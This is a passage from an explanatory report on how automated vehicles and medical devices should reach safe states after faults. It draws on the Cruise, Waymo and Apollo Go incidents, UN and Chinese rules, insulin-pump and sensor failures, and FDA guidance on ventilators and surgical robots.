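The brakes worked both times, but the car failed to detect what had happened and so chose the wrong safe state. When a person is under the car, any movement is worse than none. A designer who ranked the two states by traffic risk alone would still put pulling over first, because it is usually safer than blocking a lane. The assessors should have asked what evidence the car needs, after a collision, that nobody is underneath or against it before it may move. If its sensors can't provide that evidence, the stop has to latch until a person has checked, as an emergency stop on a machine would. Some cars will then block a lane after only scraping a bumper.

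Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would stay put after more kinds of collision. Cruise estimated in its filing that, without the change, a similar event with a risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that rate would mean one such event across the fleet about every three and a half months to three years.

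### San Francisco, 2025: cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis were supposed to treat a dark signal as a junction where everybody stops and takes turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some, the car first sent a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended its service, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

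A backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose 50 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, and so answer 100 a minute together. At 90 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 120 a minute, 600 requests are waiting after half an hour, and the next car to join the queue waits six minutes. Cars stuck at a junction can also block other cars, which then ask for help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures from that day show some robotaxis blocking others. He suspects that the industry lacks good systems for sorting such requests, but he labels this as speculation. He also speculates that the outage may have cut the wireless link, or that the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later account supports the explanation that the queue was overloaded.

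This could happen without any fault in the cars. The delay was in the decision, part of which was made in a control room. Assessors should have asked what a car does if no answer comes within, say, 20 seconds, and where it is standing at that moment. A car that requests help before it reaches the junction can still pull over, but it has fewer options if it is already partly in the crossing traffic.

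Waymo did not say how many of the cars waited or for how long, so the figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how well they performed. If only 1% of the crossings involved a stop long enough to obstruct somebody, that would be 70 obstructions in one day.

Smith also questions whether such a car should be classified as Level 4. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures, while a Level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. He accepts a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for remote help, but thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label if it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. For four years he has wanted SAE to add a minimum standard to its definition of the minimal risk condition, so that not every stop qualifies.

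Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and by revising its confirmation rules. These changes should reduce the number of requests in the next blackout. They would help less in a surge with a different cause, such as flooding or an earthquake, unless the cars can also respond safely when a request goes unanswered.

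### Wuhan, 2026: about 100 cars at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road in Wuhan, central China. Accounts of the event agree on this but differ in their details and in how well they are supported.

| Who | Account |
|---|---|
| Traffic police | Several cars stopped in the road and could not move. A preliminary assessment pointed to a system failure. Passengers got out safely and nobody was injured |
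| A passenger, speaking to Red Star News | The screen reported a fault in the driving system and promised staff within five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button, and an agent answered within seconds and blamed the network. The door opened normally |
| Ifeng, a Chinese news site | Between 80 and 100 cars stopped, some on the city's ring roads, and several vehicles ran into the back of them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the SOS button nor the on-board telephone brought effective help |

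The first two accounts come from FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) and the third from Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives the number as 100 or more. Rear-end crashes are consistent with a police report of no injuries, since many such crashes damage only the vehicles.

The cause is less certain than much of the coverage suggests. Ifeng writes that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, but it gives no source. The customer-service agent's remark about the network is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. In their notice, the police mentioned only a system failure. On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of its investigation. According to FintecDaily, Baidu had still not disclosed a cause or its repairs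 by 5 September, yet the outlet calls the event a cloud failure in the same sentence. By that date the service had restarted in some outer districts.

If the lost link was the cause, the failure lay in the choice of safe state. Losing a radio connection doesn't disable a car's steering, brakes or cameras, so the cars should have stopped at the roadside rather than in a lane of the ring road. The assessment should have checked whether a car can reach the roadside by itself with every wireless connection cut. If the cause was something else, such as a faulty update that crashed the software on all the cars, the assessor would instead want to know whether the backup controller runs any of the same software. Several of the service's cars had already stalled in Wuhan's streets in July 2024, so assessors had an earlier case to investigate.

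### When a whole fleet stops

Testing one car at a time can't reveal the risk of many cars stopping at once. Suppose each of 100 cars loses its connection for ten minutes once in every 1,000 hours of driving, independently of the others. Then at least one car is stopped less than 2% of the time, and two are very rarely stopped at once. A recovery crew could handle that, and an assessor might accept cars stopping in the lane on quiet streets. But if all the cars depend on the same cloud service and it fails once a year, that failure stops all 100 within seconds, perhaps on the same few main roads. This is a common-cause failure in which whole vehicles, rather than parts of one vehicle, fail together.

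The assessment therefore has to cover the control room, the network and the recovery crews. The team can cut the connection to a simulated fleet at rush hour and count how many cars stop in live lanes and how many block ambulance routes. It can also give the remote workers ten times the usual number of requests and measure the longest wait.

Some remedies bring their own risks. A car that keeps driving without a connection can clear the road, but its operator can no longer stop it if something else goes wrong. A time limit on such driving is a sensible compromise, provided the car uses the time to look for a good place to stop. A command that parks the whole fleet, like the one Waymo used in the blackout, works only while the cars are connected, and it could cause the jam it is meant to prevent if the wrong person sends it or it is sent at the wrong moment. Updating software across the whole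 fleet, as Waymo did with its improvements after the blackout, is the quickest way to repair a fault, but it can spread a new one just as quickly. Updating a few cars first limits the damage a faulty update can do.

### Waymo's 2026 recalls

In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) steps in mostly after the cars are on the road (Consumer Reports, 2026). NHTSA uses its investigation and recall powers to evaluate automated vehicles because its safety standards are written for vehicles with a human driver (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

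Waymo filed two recalls on the same day in November 2026, and both appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. In STPA's table of unsafe control actions, this failure belongs in the column for commands that end too soon. A car that stops at the officer's raised hand and then drives off may be more dangerous than one that never stops, because the officer, or somebody the officer has waved across, may already have stepped in front of it. An assessor should ask what ends the stop, because if the car moves when it no longer recognises the gesture, an officer could release it by accident by lowering their arm.

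The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. For now, it is keeping the cars off freeways. This reduction of the operational design domain is a quick and dependable fix because the car no longer has to recognise the hazard. Waymo cannot fix the police-signal fault this way, because an officer may direct traffic on any street. It was still working on a remedy for that fault when Rivers reported on the recalls on 30 November.

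The number of cars in a recall is also a poor measure of how often the fault occurs. All 4,488 cars run the affected software, but the rate of wrong departures depends on how many officers the cars meet and how many of the officers' signals they misread.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as those in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation 26 is also open to countries like the United States and China, which use other systems.

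Neither regulation was legally binding in December 2026. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation 185 to the parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules. The draft will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It will take effect on the day of adoption, except for parties that have objected or said they will apply it later. Each country is expected to begin its own process of turning the Global Technical Regulation into national rules. A country that decides against it only has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

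Both texts use the term "mitigated risk condition", which at least no longer suggests that the risk is as low as possible. They sort automated driving features by whether a person must be ready to take over:

- *ADSF-1* features rely on such a person. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* summarises the rule.
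- *ADSF-2* features do not, so the car has to manage every failure by itself.

The rules specify when the car must reach that condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on and perhaps the hazard lights. The car may end up, for example, in its own lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next motorway exit or in the nearest parking space. All of the options in the table above would qualify, depending on the situation and on what the system can do. Taking the system's abilities into account raises the problem of the attainable condition again, because a car with a poorer backup system is held to a lower standard.

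SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes to narrow the gap by requiring a car with either kind of feature to aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after it leaves its operational design domain. This corrects an earlier version of the guidance, which suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard. Because the car only has to aim for such a stop, the requirement still allows for a failed attempt.

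Failed attempts to reach a mitigated risk condition matter because the rules depend heavily on what makers report once the cars are in use. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks. Makers must report when a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition but failed. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper of 26 April 2026 for the drafting group, observes that the text does not require a report when the car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place. The rules also don't define an unsafe place or require a report when the car comes into conflict with other traffic on the way to its stop.

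Applied to Wuhan, this could mean that a car standing with its brake on in the middle of a ring road had done what was required, and that nothing needed reporting under this heading. A crash would probably have to be reported under another heading. But a regulator that learns only of crashes can't tell how many cars stopped in bad places without crashing. Consumer Reports, commenting on the draft, asked that NHTSA also collect, in any American scheme, whether the car started a minimal risk manoeuvre, whether it used remote assistance, and how many miles the fleet had driven. The mileage is needed to turn a count into a rate.

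Another gap is how a car must behave when the remote support it expects does not arrive. Britain suggests possible new requirements for this in a paper of October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Another British paper lists open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition and what the maker must do once a car has reached one. Answers may take years. In November, seven members, including the United States, China and the European Union, proposed a work plan under which the last drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029. The plan appears in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose author compiled it with the help of language models and warns that it is not authoritative.

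An assessor doesn't have to wait, because the safety case the rules already require can address both gaps. It can state the share of stops that should end outside live lanes and the longest time a car may wait for an answer, and compare both with the fleet's records.

### China's standard on losing remote help

China has moved faster. Its standard GB 44721-2026 was still a draft when the cars stopped in Wuhan, and the government published the final version on 30 July 2026. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, this made binding what had been a recommendation. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

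The draft completed in June addressed the failure that the press suspects occurred in Wuhan. According to Ifeng, it required the car to respond reasonably using its on-board system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and not to leave the problem to the remote helpers. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. An assessor should check the final text's exact wording, since a "reasonable" response could still include stopping in the lane.

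The standard specifies where a car should stop more precisely than the UN rules do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre and must aim to stop at the roadside, where it doesn't obstruct traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside stop unsafe. Afterwards, the user can't reactivate the system without restarting the car. A Level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. Under rules like these, a maker whose cars stop in the lane after losing their connection would have to argue that a lost connection is a severe failure, which is hard to argue when the car can still sense its surroundings, steer and brake.

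*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that Shanghai requires operators of driverless test and demonstration cars to send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. Each remote safety officer supervises one car by default, and up to three with approval. These limits are workable when one car breaks down. If 100 cars stop together and each officer supervises three, 34 officers have to deal with up to three stranded cars each. If staff must also arrive within the 15 minutes, and nobody can attend to two cars in that time, the operator needs about 100 people on call near the cars. An operator that can't afford that many staff needs cars that can move out of traffic on their own.

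## Medical devices that must not simply stop

A ventilator that stops can kill its patient without touching anybody, so its safe state has to include the patient's body.

How long a patient can wait after a ventilator stops depends on how much oxygen the body holds. A resting adult uses about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute. After a normal breath out, healthy lungs hold about 2.5 litres of gas. If the patient has been breathing ordinary air, about 350 millilitres of that is oxygen, enough for about 84 seconds. The blood holds some more, but patients who need a ventilator often start with less in their lungs. If the ventilator had been supplying pure oxygen, healthy lungs would hold about 2.2 litres of it, enough for nearly nine minutes.

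The table gives rough times to serious harm for three devices.

| Device | If it stops | If it continues wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Hours, as the last insulin wears off | Perhaps an hour with far too much insulin; hours with too little |
| Ventilator | A minute or two, if the patient can't breathe unaided | A few breaths at a dangerous pressure; hours or days with a slightly wrong setting |
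| Surgical robot | Minutes or longer at a quiet moment; much less if the patient is bleeding | A fraction of a second if an instrument cuts a blood vessel |

An insulin overdose usually does harm sooner than a stopped pump, so withholding insulin for a while is often safer than delivering it based on bad information. A ventilator can't safely pause in the same way, because the patient may depend on it to breathe. A surgical robot that may be moving wrongly should freeze at once, but somebody still needs to finish the operation.

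### Insulin delivery as a loop

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An automated system doses it in a loop:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, which lags some minutes behind the blood.
2. An algorithm compares the reading with a target and sets a dose.
3. A pump pushes the insulin under the skin.
4. The body absorbs it over several hours, and blood sugar falls.

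Meals, exercise and illness change the last step from day to day. The delays matter too. Blood sugar below about 4 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) is too low. If it is falling by 0.1 mmol/L a minute and the reading is 10 minutes old, it has already dropped to 4.0 when the screen shows a comfortable 5.0.

Insulin already under the skin keeps acting after the pump stops, just as a moving robot's momentum carries it forward after its power is cut. Suppose one unit lowers a user's blood sugar by 3 mmol/L, and she needs one unit an hour to keep it steady. If she is at 7 mmol/L with 1.5 units in her body beyond what she needs, her blood sugar is heading for 2.5 mmol/L, which is dangerously low. Switching off the pump only withholds the steady supply, so it takes an hour and a half to offset the extra insulin. The effect on her blood sugar comes even later, so she has to eat sugar as well.

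The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, covers loops like this one in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The agency suggests that makers limit the total dose, including what the device has delivered but the body has not yet responded to. The limit has to act well before the reading looks dangerous, much as the warehouse robot has to brake before it reaches the shelf.

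### When the sensor goes silent

Suppose the user goes to bed with high blood sugar. To bring it down, the algorithm raises the pump's rate to 3 units an hour, and then the sensor comes loose. The table compares three things the pump could do over the next six hours.

| Response | Insulin delivered | Compared with her steady need |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last commanded rate | 18 units | 12 too many |
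| Switch to a preset 1 unit an hour | 6 units | About right |
| Stop | None | 6 too few |

Keeping the last command could kill her, and is the same design error as a motor drive that holds its last velocity. The FDA gives the middle row as an example of a reasonable response, in which the device alerts the user and continues the treatment at a predetermined level without sensor feedback. Even that isn't safe indefinitely. If exercise has cut her need to 0.7 units an hour, the preset rate delivers 1.8 units too many by morning, enough to lower her blood sugar by 5.4 mmol/L.

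The pump also needs a rule for how long to wait before it switches to its fallback rate, because readings can go missing for a few minutes when somebody lies on the sensor. At 3 units an hour, a 20-minute wait delivers about 0.7 units too many, which lowers her glucose by 2 mmol/L. A two-hour wait delivers 4 units too many and lowers it by 12 mmol/L. An assessor therefore needs three facts about the pump: how long it waits, what its fallback rate is, and when and how loudly it sounds the alarm. The assessor tests this by removing the sensor while the pump is delivering at its highest rate.

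If the user injects 4 units of insulin by hand while automatic dosing is off, the algorithm has no record of them and may dose for the same high reading again when it restarts. The FDA recommends that the device ask the user about any such treatment before it resumes automatic dosing.

### When the sensor reads wrongly

A pump can detect that a reading is missing. A wrong reading is harder to handle because the control loop responds to it as if it were the actual level in the patient's blood.

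Suppose the sensor reads 4 mmol/L too low and the target is 6. The algorithm withholds insulin until the screen shows 6, when the patient's blood sugar is actually 10. In this simple model, it has to withhold only 1.3 units, once. Many adults use about 40 units a day, so the shortfall would not stand out from normal variation. From then on, the reading is on target, the doses look ordinary, and no alarm sounds. A plausibility check would also accept a reading of 6.

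If the sensor reads 4 too high instead, the screen still shows 6, but her blood sugar is 2 and she may lose consciousness. Withholding insulin protects her in this case but makes things worse when the sensor reads too low, so a designer can't choose one safe response to a sensor error without knowing its direction.

The FDA describes a related problem with closed loops in general. By adjusting the treatment, a device can hold steady a measurement that would otherwise have drifted and set off the bedside monitor's alarm, even as the patient deteriorates. The FDA therefore recommends showing how much treatment the device is giving, and warning the user when it has been delivering at its limit for longer than expected without reaching the target. On the pump, that would reveal a large sensor error but probably not the one above.

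### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

Both errors have happened. In September 2024, Abbott recalled some FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors because they could read too high; two injuries and no deaths were known at that point (epocrates, *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled*, 2024).

The opposite error did much more recorded harm. On 24 November 2025, Abbott told customers that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors gave readings lower than the user's actual blood sugar. According to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by 7 January 2026. The FDA published an early alert on 2 December 2025 and put the recall in its most serious class on 4 February 2026.

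Abbott found the fault through internal testing, and the cause was a manufacturing problem, not an algorithm. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that about 3 million affected sensors were distributed in the United States and that all seven deaths occurred elsewhere. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* reports that about 60 of the injuries were in the United States. That is about one reported injury for every 50,000 American sensors. The worldwide figure of 860 can't be used to calculate this rate, because the 3 million covers only American sensors. The true rate could be higher, because users who feel ill may never suspect the sensor, or lower, because the sensor may not have caused every reported injury.

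The FDA says patients can be harmed when they trust a falsely low glucose reading, because they may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. An automated pump acting on the same reading would withhold the insulin by itself. The FDA doesn't report how many of the injured patients used an automated pump.

Patients were told to check their serial numbers, throw away affected sensors, and use a separate blood glucose meter whenever a reading didn't match their symptoms. The meter is a good second channel because it tests a drop of blood and doesn't share the sensor's manufacturing fault, as another sensor from the same box might. But it helps only if the patient feels that something is wrong, and an automated system gives people fewer reasons to check.

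Measuring ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, could help reveal a blood sugar sensor that reads too low. If ketones rise while the sugar reading is low or normal, the reading may be wrong. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency authorised the first wearable device that continuously measures both blood sugar and ketones. An assessor would still have to check whether one fault in the wearable can corrupt both measurements.

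Like sensors, insulin pumps can fail. The same FDA list includes a July 2026 recall of Insulet's Omnipod pods, which are insulin pumps worn on the skin.

### What the medical standards and the FDA ask for

IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, requires a device to stay safe after any single fault. *J&J Power Failures, FDA Data Rules, and Top QMSR Hot Spots*, from the industry newsletter Synaptic Digest, applies this requirement to power supplies, describing loss of the main supply as foreseeable and noting that a software error in the power-management chip could keep the backup battery from taking over.

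An assessor can apply the single-fault rule to a ventilator by using a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) that traces each failure through to its effect on the patient. Unnoticed faults make this harder. If the battery died months ago and no check revealed it, the next power cut is only one new fault, but the patient stops receiving breaths. The ventilator's battery must therefore be tested often enough to find the first fault before a second is likely. The rule also doesn't help an assessor judge a device that gives the wrong treatment when no part has failed.

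IEC 60601-1-10 covers devices that adjust treatment by themselves. Its term for the safe state is *fallback mode*, which the device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. The standard requires the maker to describe that mode, analyse the disturbances the control loop will meet, and specify how the loop responds, including how far it overshoots and how long it takes to settle. It also covers alarms and a log of the loop's variables, which investigators need after an incident.

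The FDA's 2023 guidance recommends following this standard and adds advice of its own. None of it is binding. The advice applies to ventilators that adjust oxygen and machines that control anaesthesia as well as to insulin systems, and several points bear directly on a safe stop:

- The device should start automatic treatment only when it has enough information about the patient.
- Hard limits should apply whatever the algorithm calculates. A machine that mixes anaesthetic gases, for example, should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the share in ordinary air.
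- A sensor that is accurate enough for a person to read may not be accurate enough to drive a loop.
- A maker who uses somebody else's sensor or pump should check its recall history and watch for later changes to it.
- Two loops on one patient can disturb each other. An anaesthetic can lower blood pressure, so a second loop that controls blood pressure with another drug has to allow for it.

The advice on components is the argument about certified parts applied to medicine. The maker of an insulin system could have made no mistakes in the algorithm and still have had to deal with Abbott's recall.

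### When a surgical robot reports a fault

In most robotic surgery, a surgeon sits at a console and the robot's arms copy the surgeon's hand movements inside the patient. In a draft manual for the da Vinci Si, an older model, Intuitive Surgical (2014) distinguishes recoverable faults, which the team can clear during the operation, from non-recoverable ones, which require a restart.

| Event | What happens to the arms | What the team does |
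|---|---|---|
| Recoverable fault in one arm | The affected arm stops working | Clears the fault, or disables the arm |
| Somebody presses the emergency stop | Instruments and camera stay in their last commanded position | Presses "Recover" to continue |
| The patient cart loses its mains supply | They run on a battery with basic functions | Uses the battery to remove the equipment from the patient safely |
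| Non-recoverable fault | They need a restart | Takes out every instrument, restarts and puts them back |
| Somebody presses the emergency power-off button | They lose all power | Restarts, or pushes the arms away by hand |

The emergency stop holds the instruments still because letting them go limp inside a patient could tear tissue. Closed grips stay closed, though they may hold less firmly. If an instrument is gripping tissue when the system fails, staff can open it with a manual release tool. If the system is still working, the company warns staff to press the emergency stop before using the tool, because the instrument could otherwise move.

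Restarting the system during an operation temporarily cuts the video picture on the surgeon's console and the touchscreen. If the team can't safely take an instrument out, somebody has to watch the arm holding it closely in case it moves. If the fault persists, the team removes the instruments and camera, disconnects the arms from the tubes that lead into the body, moves the arms aside, and converts to open surgery.

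Calling a fault "recoverable" can be misleading. ECRI (2018), a patient-safety organisation, describes a manufacturing variation that could cause a persistent "recoverable" fault and leave a surgical robot's arm inoperable. The team could disable that arm and continue with the others, or switch to another surgical approach.

In another case, arms stopped because the sensors that check them had failed. Each joint had a secondary position sensor, which the system compared with the primary one. According to a safety notice from Intuitive Surgical, secondary sensors from one lot failed early, and the disagreement triggered a fault that left the system in a safe state. A needless stop like this would interrupt production on a factory arm, but during surgery it may harm the patient. Intuitive's *Important safety information* acknowledges that converting to another surgical technique can mean a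 longer operation, more time under anaesthesia and more complications.

Devices have also stayed in use when they should not have. Areazine's *Intuitive Surgical Recalls da Vinci X, Xi, and 5 Surgical Systems* reports a recall of 219 systems in which a software error let arms stay in clinical use after they had failed a diagnostic test. The test checks for bent or misaligned drive screws, which can later break from fatigue.

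Neither case gives a rate of harm. The 219 are systems, not injured patients, and a recall may come before anyone is hurt. Calculating a rate also requires the number of operations. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* reports more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025. At that volume, even a rare fault could affect many patients. If one in 10,000 procedures ended in a conversion because of a fault, that would be about 310 patients in a year.

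### Which of these devices learn

None of the failures above came from machine learning. Abbott's sensors had a manufacturing problem, and the da Vinci cases involved hardware or ordinary software. The da Vinci uses conventional control to make its arms follow the surgeon. Insulin systems on the market have mostly calculated doses from a mathematical model of the body or from fixed rules, even when they adapt to the user over time.

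The FDA's 2023 guidance allows all three approaches. Fixed rules can still be unsafe. If doctors tested a dosing table by adjusting a drip once an hour, an algorithm that applies the table more often may treat the patient differently. For machine learning, the FDA asks makers to describe the model, its training and how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. The guidance has no specific recommendations on designing or testing a learned controller, and the FDA advises makers to discuss their plans with the agency.

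More recent documents haven't filled that gap. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices has been a draft since January 2025, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. According to a summary by the law firm Covington (2026), the risk depends on how strongly the software directs or takes an action and on the consequences of a wrong output. Software that set insulin doses by itself would rank high on both.

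One approach proposed in that paper would evaluate the finished device as people will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The warehouse robot led to the same conclusion, although the discussion paper is not binding.

Learned control may matter next in surgery. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems (RAPS, *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*). In September 2026 it issued draft guidance on surgical robots, which covers stability, delays, motion control, software and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). On 2 and 3 December it held a workshop on robots that act autonomously or work under remote control. *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (FDA, 2026) says the workshop was meant to deepen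 the agency's own understanding, which suggests that firm requirements for autonomy are some way off.

A learned surgical controller would weaken the fault system described above. A check that compares two position sensors catches an arm that isn't where it should be. If the controller picks the wrong tissue, the arm goes where it was commanded to go and no fault appears. Somebody has to notice the error and press the stop. This might take half a second, in which an instrument moving at 20 millimetres a second travels a centimetre, and after the stop it stays in the wrong place. An assessor should therefore ask for limits on where the instrument can go that don't depend on the learned controller.

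### Handing over to a person

Nearly every fallback in this section ends with a person taking over. That is a safe state only if the person is there, understands what has happened and can act in time.

Suppose the ventilator patient with 84 seconds of oxygen is in a hospital where the alarm sounds after 15 seconds, a nurse arrives 45 seconds later, and connecting a hand-operated breathing bag takes another 30. The total is 90 seconds, which is six seconds too long. A faster alarm, a bag beside every bed or a second ventilator would fix this in theory, but the team has to check by timing real staff on a busy night. A patient at home needs a carer within earshot as well as the equipment. Ventilator failures are a current concern, and between May and September 2026 the FDA posted notices about models from Philips, ResMed and React Health, among others.

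The FDA recommends that manufacturers account for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and that the fallback mode not hinder the user from taking over. The user also needs to know why automatic control ended, how much treatment the device has delivered and how the patient has been doing. Without that information, a doctor who takes over a drug infusion may give another dose while the last one is still working.

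Automation can make the backup worse over time. The FDA's guidance lists complacency, automation bias (believing the machine without checking) and loss of skills that people no longer practise. A surgical team that rarely converts to open surgery will be slower when it must. If the surgeon is operating from another city, someone in the room must be able to convert without them.

The hardest case is a person asleep at home alone with an insulin pump. If the pump delivers too little insulin, the harm develops over hours, so an alarm has time to work. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which leads to confusion and then unconsciousness, so the fault disables the person who is supposed to respond to it. This is a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats both the pump and its human backup. The pump therefore has to cut insulin by itself when blood sugar is falling, and the designer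 can't count the sleeping user as a backup for an overdose.

False alarms reduce the protection further. If the pump sounds two false alarms a week at night and one real emergency occurs each year, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. A tired user may learn to silence them without waking fully, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. Raising the volume won't prevent this, and removing the false alarms may delay the real one, as with the warehouse robot's person detector.

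The maker can measure how well the handover works by staging alarms on unannounced nights in the homes of people who have used the pump for months. If users sleep through one alarm in five, and each of 100,000 users has one real emergency a year, they will sleep through 20,000 emergencies a year. The pump's fallback has to keep those people safe until morning.
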